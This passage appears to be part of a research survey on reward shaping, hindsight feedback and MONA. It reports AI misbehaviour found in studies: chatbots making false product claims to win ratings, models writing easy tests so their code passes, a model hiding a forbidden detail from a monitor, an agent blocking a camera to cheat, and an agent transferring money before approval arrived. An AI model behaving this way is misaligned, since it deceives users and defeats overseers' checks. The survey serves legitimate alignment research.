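Zhao and colleagues reward changes in the milestone score but don't claim to leave the best policy unchanged. They use a discount of 0.99 in the shaping formula and about 0.94 when adding up later rewards, so that credit depends on how the agent reaches a result. Ignoring the ordinary 0.99 discount, an agent that reaches full progress on the first of three steps and keeps it earns 1, while one that reaches it only on the third step earns about 0.90. An agent that reaches full progress on the first step, loses it on the second and recovers it on the third earns about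 0.95.

Their formula is the same as generalized advantage estimation with λ = 0.95, except that the judge's score replaces the value network's prediction and needn't be zero at the end. The judge's errors therefore don't cancel, and a success 50 steps away has less than 5 percent of its full weight. Even a perfect judge would bias the credit, because it measures what the agent has done, not its chance of success. For example, an agent that has picked up the cup but has no time left to wash it has made progress but can no longer succeed.

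Despite this, the method beat training on final results in all six comparisons, across three models in the two worlds with three runs each. The gains ranged from 3.1 to 8.3 percentage points. The largest took a 7-billion-parameter model from 66.4 to 74.7 percent in ScienceWorld. The progress scores may not explain all of the improvement, because the new method differed from the baseline in two other ways. It credited each step separately, while the baseline gave every action in an attempt the same credit. The new method also used a successful demonstration of each task, which the baseline did not.

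### Repeated bonuses and one-time milestones

Language models can also write the whole reward program, with no formula restricting how it rewards progress. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (Wang, Tang and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote such programs for small agents in grid worlds and simulated robots. In one grid world, DoorKey-8×8, the agent has to find a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. One program gave a reward of 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles, like the bicycle that circled its starting point, and reached the goal only about 5 percent of the time.

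The team calls this *reward flooding*, one of two common failures. In the other, the program had errors about how the environment works, such as mixing up the numbers that stand for different actions. More rarely, the bonuses were too small to have any effect.

A one-time bonus for picking up the key can't keep growing the way a bonus for each step can, but Wang and colleagues point out that it can still change which behaviour is best. Suppose the key earns 0.2 and the goal earns 1. A policy that always gets the key but reaches the goal half the time averages 0.70. A policy that gets the key in only 55 percent of attempts, and reaches the goal in those same attempts, averages 0.66 even though it reaches the goal more often. The agent also keeps a one-time bonus after losing the key, which isn't true of TEV's reward.

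With no extra reward, the agents succeeded 2.3 percent of the time in DoorKey-8×8. With reward programs that Haiku wrote in one try, they averaged 58.3 percent, but some programs worked almost perfectly and others not at all. In a separate test with five training runs for each of five programs, the choice of program explained an estimated 96 percent of the variation in success. Extra rewards lowered success in some worlds. In LavaGap, where the agent must avoid lava, it fell from 64.4 to 38.2 percent.

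Wang and colleagues then gave Haiku warnings about likely failures and let it revise its programs after short training runs. Success in DoorKey-8×8 rose to 97.6 percent, but much of the gain may come from simply telling the model which mistakes to avoid. The team also gave three language models the same advice on their first attempt and compared revised and unrevised programs in two worlds. None of the six differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

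One of the warnings also backfired. It was meant to flag agents that earned high rewards but rarely succeeded. The software never records a success on running tasks, so the warning appeared every time, and Haiku responded by removing parts of the reward that had been working.

### Partial credit and finished work

An agent that improves its partial scores may not finish more tasks. *Bank-World* gives some evidence about this, though it only tested existing models. Four models made eight attempts at each of 50 banking assignments. In half of the assignments, a simulated employee answered questions, approved actions and changed instructions along the way. Failing a mandatory requirement, such as getting approval before a payment, sets the score to zero. Otherwise, the score is the weighted share of requirements the agent met, and a full pass means meeting them all.

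| Model | Single message: average score | Single message: full passes | With an employee: average score | With an employee: full passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.513 | 38.5% | 0.510 | 36.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.438 | 42.0% | 0.538 | 44.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.390 | 34.0% | 0.426 | 36.5% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.638 | 55.0% | 0.439 | 42.5% |

On the single-message assignments, Gemini had a higher average score than Opus but fewer full passes. With a simulated employee, Gemini had the same mixed result against Sol. The mixed results came from near misses. Gemini received partial credit averaging about 0.91 on 28 of its 200 single-message attempts, while Opus received partial credit on only four.

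These reversals may be due to chance. Rupawalla compared every pair of models on both measures in both settings, allowing for how much the results might change with a different selection of assignments. Only three of the 24 differences held up, all of them leads for Sol on the single-message assignments, and neither reversal was among them. In one assignment about seasonal funding, Gemini averaged 0.922 but never fully passed, while Opus averaged 0.856 and fully passed four times out of eight. Two equally good models would differ by that many passes about 8 percent of the time, and this is one of the clearest cases among 50 assignments.

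The choice of judge matters less for the reversals. GPT-6.1 Sol did the main grading, and when Claude Opus 5.5 graded the same attempts, Gemini still had the higher average in both comparisons. With the second judge, however, Gemini replaced Opus as the model with the highest average with a simulated employee, by 0.005. Both judges were among the models tested.

Using the average score as the reward would favour Gemini's results over Opus's on the single-message assignments. TEV's formula, which adds a quarter of the average score to the pass rate, would favour Opus, with 0.530 to Gemini's 0.513. The same formula puts Sol ahead of Gemini in the other setting.

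Good partial work was also an unreliable sign that an agent would finish. The judge accepted the agent's main decision in 574 of the single-message attempts, but in 173 of these the agent didn't complete the actions the assignment required.

A progress score based only on the current state can also miss how the agent got there. In one assignment, Gemini had approval to transfer $43,650, found evidence for a larger amount and asked for approval of $51,800. It read that the new request was still pending and transferred the $51,800 anyway. The approval came three minutes later, but the attempt scored zero. In another attempt, Gemini waited for approval before making the same transfer and received full marks. TEV's reward depends only on the agent's final files and whether they pass, so two such attempts would earn the same reward unless the files recorded the order of events.

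## Experiments on approval given before the consequences are known

Someone who approves a bank transfer before the money moves can see the whole action but must predict its consequences. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that people judge partial behaviour in the same way, by imagining what is likely to follow. If so, their feedback is only as good as their predictions. In two experiments published in January 2025, such feedback taught chatbots to mislead customers in one case and kept models from cheating in the other.

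### Advice that pleases customers until they act on it

In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) studied chatbots that advise shoppers. A customer chooses among three products and has one firm requirement, such as 8K resolution in a television. Only the chatbot can see the list of each product's features. The customer asks questions, buys one product or none, and rates the service.

The team measured the real benefit to the customer as a *utility*. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying a product that doesn't meet the requirement scores −1. Otherwise, the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price the customer paid. In one example, television A costs $1,860 and television C costs $1,438, and both have 8K resolution. Television B costs $1,010, but the list doesn't give its resolution. Buying C scores 1, and buying A scores 1,438/1,860, or about 0.77.

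The team trained chatbots on comparisons between pairs of conversations, judged by a language model playing the customer. With immediate feedback, the judge chose the more satisfying conversation without learning how the purchase turned out. With hindsight feedback, a language model simulated the outcome before the judge chose, such as whether the product met the customer's requirement. In a check on ten scenarios, the judge's preferences always matched those of most human participants.

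The table shows results for a chatbot with 7 billion parameters, trained either with PPO or with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains directly on the recorded comparisons. The satisfaction scale runs from −1 to 1.

| Training | Satisfaction | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, immediate feedback | 0.97 | −0.71 |
| PPO, hindsight feedback | 0.41 | 0.18 |
| PPO, hindsight simulated by the chatbot's own model | 0.49 | 0.12 |
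| DPO, immediate feedback | 0.95 | −0.51 |
| DPO, hindsight feedback | 0.35 | 0.18 |

No purchase scores below −1, so an average of −0.71 means at least 71 percent of customers bought something unsuitable. They would have done better to leave the shop, yet they gave almost perfect ratings. In the television example, a chatbot trained with immediate feedback said B had 8K resolution, and the customer bought B, while a chatbot trained with hindsight recommended C.

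Liang and colleagues then tested two larger chatbots on 200 people, who rated the service after deciding and again after learning whether their purchase met the requirement. Buyers could then keep or return the product, and the team used this choice to measure regret.

| | Immediate-feedback chatbot | Hindsight chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| First rating, out of 5 | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Second rating, out of 5 | 2.65 | 3.71 |
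| Utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

The first ratings barely differed, so an overseer relying on them would have had no reason to prefer the chatbot that gave better advice. The study covered only ten shopping scenarios with prepared replies, and the purchases were imaginary.

*Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in everyday use. A browser extension prompted eight people to rate their chatbot conversations, and to rate them again when it detected a related event, such as a booking confirmation. Over two weeks it recorded 182 conversations, 71 of them with a second rating. Trust changed between the two ratings, mostly downwards (p = 0.045). This is weak evidence, because trust was one of six qualities people rated. If none had changed and the tests were independent, at least one would still pass the 0.05 threshold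 about a quarter of the time.

### Why a simulated outcome can help

The chatbot's own model was a less accurate simulator than the larger one, but training with it still produced positive utility. Liang and colleagues explain that the chatbot's words can change what a customer expects from a purchase, but needn't change what the simulator predicts. The trainer can keep the chatbot's words from affecting the prediction by leaving the conversation out of the simulator's prompt.

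Suppose a customer wants 8K resolution, the cheapest television lacks it, and the simulator correctly reports whether a television has it only 70 percent of the time. Under immediate feedback, a false claim that the cheap television has 8K earns a high rating whenever the customer believes it. With the simulator, a customer who buys the cheap television is shown a good outcome 30 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for a television that has 8K. A more persuasive claim wouldn't change either figure, so honest advice earns a higher rating on average.

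The simulator's errors can still depend on which product the customer buys. If it consistently overrates one brand, the chatbot will learn during training to steer customers towards that brand.

The overseer also sees only the outcome of the choice the customer made. In one failure the team reports, a customer wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770. The chatbot trained with hindsight said only the $950 model was suitable, and the customer bought it. The dishwasher met the requirement, so this kind of hindsight wouldn't reveal that the customer had overpaid by $180. The team also tested a fuller version of hindsight, in which the judge sees all the relevant information.

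Some consequences also arrive after the simulation ends. Liang and colleagues prove that if it covers N steps, the estimated difference in utility between two policies is off by at most

γᴺ⁺¹(r_max − r_min)/(1 − γ),

where γ is the discount and r_max and r_min are the largest and smallest possible rewards for a step. With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, this limit is about 3.1 after 10 steps and 0.05 after 50, compared with a largest possible total of 10. The proof doesn't cover errors in the simulation itself.

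### Training each step on approval alone

A chatbot's claims don't change whether a television has 8K resolution, but in other tasks the policy can influence how the trainer measures the outcome. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) studied a model that writes tests for a program, then writes the program, and is rewarded when the program passes those tests. The model can raise its reward by writing tests that are correct but too easy.

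The team at Google DeepMind calls this *multi-step reward hacking*, because the reward depends on at least two steps, none of which is enough alone. An overseer may see nothing wrong with any single step. The team's method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval (MONA), prevents later rewards from reinforcing earlier steps.

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the policy learns to choose the action aᵢ in state sᵢ that maximises

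r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[ γr(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ²r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + … ].

MONA replaces this with

rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the overseer's approval, a judgment of how useful the action will be later. The update is *myopic* because it ignores everything that happens after the step. The policy can still learn long plans, but only because the overseer approves of the steps that lead to them.

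Suppose a thorough set of tests and an easy set are equally correct, and the overseer gives each 0.95. The model's code passes 60 percent of the thorough tests and all of the easy ones. With no discount, the credit for writing each set is as follows.

| Tests | Overseer's score | Later reward for the code | Credit in ordinary training | Credit under MONA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thorough | 0.95 | 0.60 | 1.55 | 0.95 |
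| Easy | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.95 | 0.95 |

Ordinary training favours easy tests, but MONA itself favours neither easy nor thorough ones, so it removes the incentive to cheat even if the overseer doesn't recognise the cheating. However, it also gives the model no reason to write thorough tests unless the overseer values them. If the overseer scored easy tests slightly higher because they contain fewer mistakes, MONA would also teach the model to write easy tests.

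Farquhar and colleagues prove that under MONA a policy has no incentive to control later states or rewards. It still has an incentive to influence the approval of its current step, for example by making a bad action look good.

Under MONA, unlike in potential-based shaping, no later rewards cancel the overseer's errors, so the approval has to be good enough to train on by itself.

### Results in three test environments

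In all three environments, the team gave MONA and ordinary training the same rewards and changed only whether later rewards affected earlier steps. For the programming task, the team trained Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash ten times with each method. Ordinary training produced easy tests and higher measured rewards than MONA, but its programs did worse on good tests that the team had held back. To leave room for improvement, the team had prompted the model to program badly, which may have affected what it tried during training.

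In another task, the model had to summarise loan applications without revealing a detail it wasn't allowed to use, then make a decision from each summary. Ordinary training taught it to convey the detail in ways that a monitor missed. With MONA, its decisions didn't depend on the detail and were about as accurate as they could be without it.

The last environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid where an agent should push one box into a hole. A camera ends the attempt when it sees a box go in, but the agent can block the camera with one box and then score by pushing both in. In a version with a neural network, the agent cheated this way in 91.5 percent of attempts after ordinary training and behaved as intended in 7.7 percent. With MONA and exact approval scores, it never cheated and behaved as intended in 99.9 percent of attempts.

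The team also varied how many steps ahead the agent optimised. Looking further ahead made cheating more likely. When the team added noise to the approval scores, the agent had to look further ahead to do well, but some settings still gave good performance without cheating.

Cheating returned when the approval depended on outcomes. In the loan task, the team had a frozen copy of the model finish the work and used the result to score the summary. The model in training learned to write summaries that steered the frozen copy towards decisions based on the forbidden detail. Optimising only one step ahead didn't prevent this, because the approval already included the later reward.

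MONA therefore rules out many of the step scores in earlier sections, because rollout labels, prover progress and SHAPE's potential all come from letting a model continue and checking the result. If a value network learned from outcomes, using its predictions as approval would also make the approval depend on outcomes. This dependence matters less for mathematics problems with known answers, because the policy can't change the answer key.

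In *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, Heath (2026) replaced the exact scores with a learned overseer, which subtracted the predicted chance of cheating from the predicted chance of intended behaviour. In the best run, the agent never cheated but behaved as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. As Heath acknowledges, the agent may have learned too little to cheat, because this run lasted 1,536 training steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. The overseer also needed examples in which someone had already identified cheating, but MONA is meant for cases where the overseer can't detect it.

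### The dispute over supervising processes

Ought's *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, a 2022 post by Stuhlmüller and Byun, had already made a broader case for judging work by its reasoning. Ought was a research organisation building an AI research assistant. The post argued that outcomes often arrive too late to train on, as with forecasts and public policy over several decades. People can still trust some work before seeing its results, as engineers trusted the James Webb Space Telescope because they understood its parts and its deployment plan.

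Outcome-based training would reward a business adviser for decisions that later made money, while process-based training would reward decisions that a supervisor, with help from AI tools, considered good beforehand. Ought warned that a powerful system trained on outcomes would eventually find ways to produce good measurements without good results. OpenAI later made the related argument that process feedback directly trains models to produce reasoning that people endorse.

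Ought recognised that developers would be tempted to tune a whole system for its final score, even if this made the parts harder to understand. A reader replied that a large system of understandable parts may be no easier to check than a model trained for a clearly specified outcome. In that case, the reader argued, people might make better use of their limited time by specifying the outcome.

*Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA* (Byrnes, 2023) criticises a more specific proposal that Holden Karnofsky described. In this proposal, an AI thinks without access to the outside world and suggests an action, and an auditor sometimes scores the action before anyone carries it out. The score affects only the thinking since the previous action. Byrnes added "MONA" to the title in 2025, and Rohin Shah, one of MONA's developers, has confirmed that MONA and the proposal are the same idea.

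Byrnes agrees that this would avoid rewarding an AI for gaining power through real-world actions that nobody noticed. But an AI could still develop harmful long-term goals if those goals helped it predict what the auditor would approve. In *MONA*, a blog post about the experiments, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah also accept that removing an incentive from training doesn't guarantee that a model lacks the corresponding goal.

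Byrnes's stronger objection is that the method could make a capable AI nearly useless. Suppose an AI designing an aeroplane proposes asking a supplier at what temperature it tempers the steel in its bolts. This may be the right question, but the auditor would need to understand much of the design to know that. To train the AI to ask it, the auditor would also have to prefer it to thousands of similar questions that wouldn't help.

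If the AI says it is unsure about a rule and asks to buy a $225 safety standard, the auditor also can't tell whether it really is unsure. Training therefore favours purchases that look informative to the auditor, which may not be the ones the AI needs.

An auditor may also reject a good action because no human understands why it works. In 2016, expert commentators thought a move by AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, was a mistake, but it turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues cite this move and agree that MONA would probably not have learned it. They accept this loss when a plan that humans can't understand could be dangerous, but they did not recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025.

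In the discussion under the blog post, Shah suggests letting an overseer see the immediate result of each action when an agent uses a computer, along with the agent's earlier steps. If the overseer wrongly approved a click on a restaurant's menu, it could then approve going back and clicking the booking link. This would help with mistakes that are visible straight away, but not with the aeroplane question, whose value may become clear only much later.

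The MONA experiments don't settle how much performance the method would lose on such work. The language-model tasks had two steps and Camera Dropbox is a tiny grid, so the overseer needed little context. MONA improved real performance in the programming task, where the outcome measure was easy to exploit. Byrnes also expects a small loss or even a gain for current systems, and predicts a large loss for a different kind of future AI.

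### When to judge before the outcome

The two experiments differ in what the policy can influence. In the shop, the chatbot shapes the customer's expectations while the television's features stay the same. Judging before the outcome causes the error there because the customer's predictions are less reliable than the outcome itself. In the programming task, the model writes the tests that determine the later reward, but an overseer can check whether each test is correct without relying on that reward. Early judgment therefore protects against a less reliable measure of the outcome.

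Each method can fail on the other's task. If MONA used a customer's immediate rating as its approval for a whole conversation, the chatbot would still learn to make false claims. Farquhar and colleagues call this *single-step reward hacking*, which MONA doesn't address. If an overseer of the programming task learned only that the code had passed every test, hindsight would make the easy tests look better. Hindsight would help only if the simulation also showed the program failing on inputs that the model's tests had missed.

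Farquhar and colleagues consider simulated outcomes riskier than an overseer's own predictions because a policy may learn to influence whoever acts in the simulation. The dishwasher conversation is a mild example, since the customer's choice determined what the judge saw. Farquhar and colleagues recommend keeping foresight feedback and finding other ways to make it harder to fool.

In the shop, a trainer could do this by giving the overseer the product list. The overseer could then reject the false claim about the television before anyone bought it, and would also notice the cheaper dishwasher. This would satisfy MONA's rule, because the judgment wouldn't depend on what happened after the sale.

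Advice about policies that play out over several decades is harder to judge, because the outcomes arrive too late and the overseer's forecast may depend on the adviser's argument. A simulation could help only if its predictions drew on evidence that the adviser hadn't selected.
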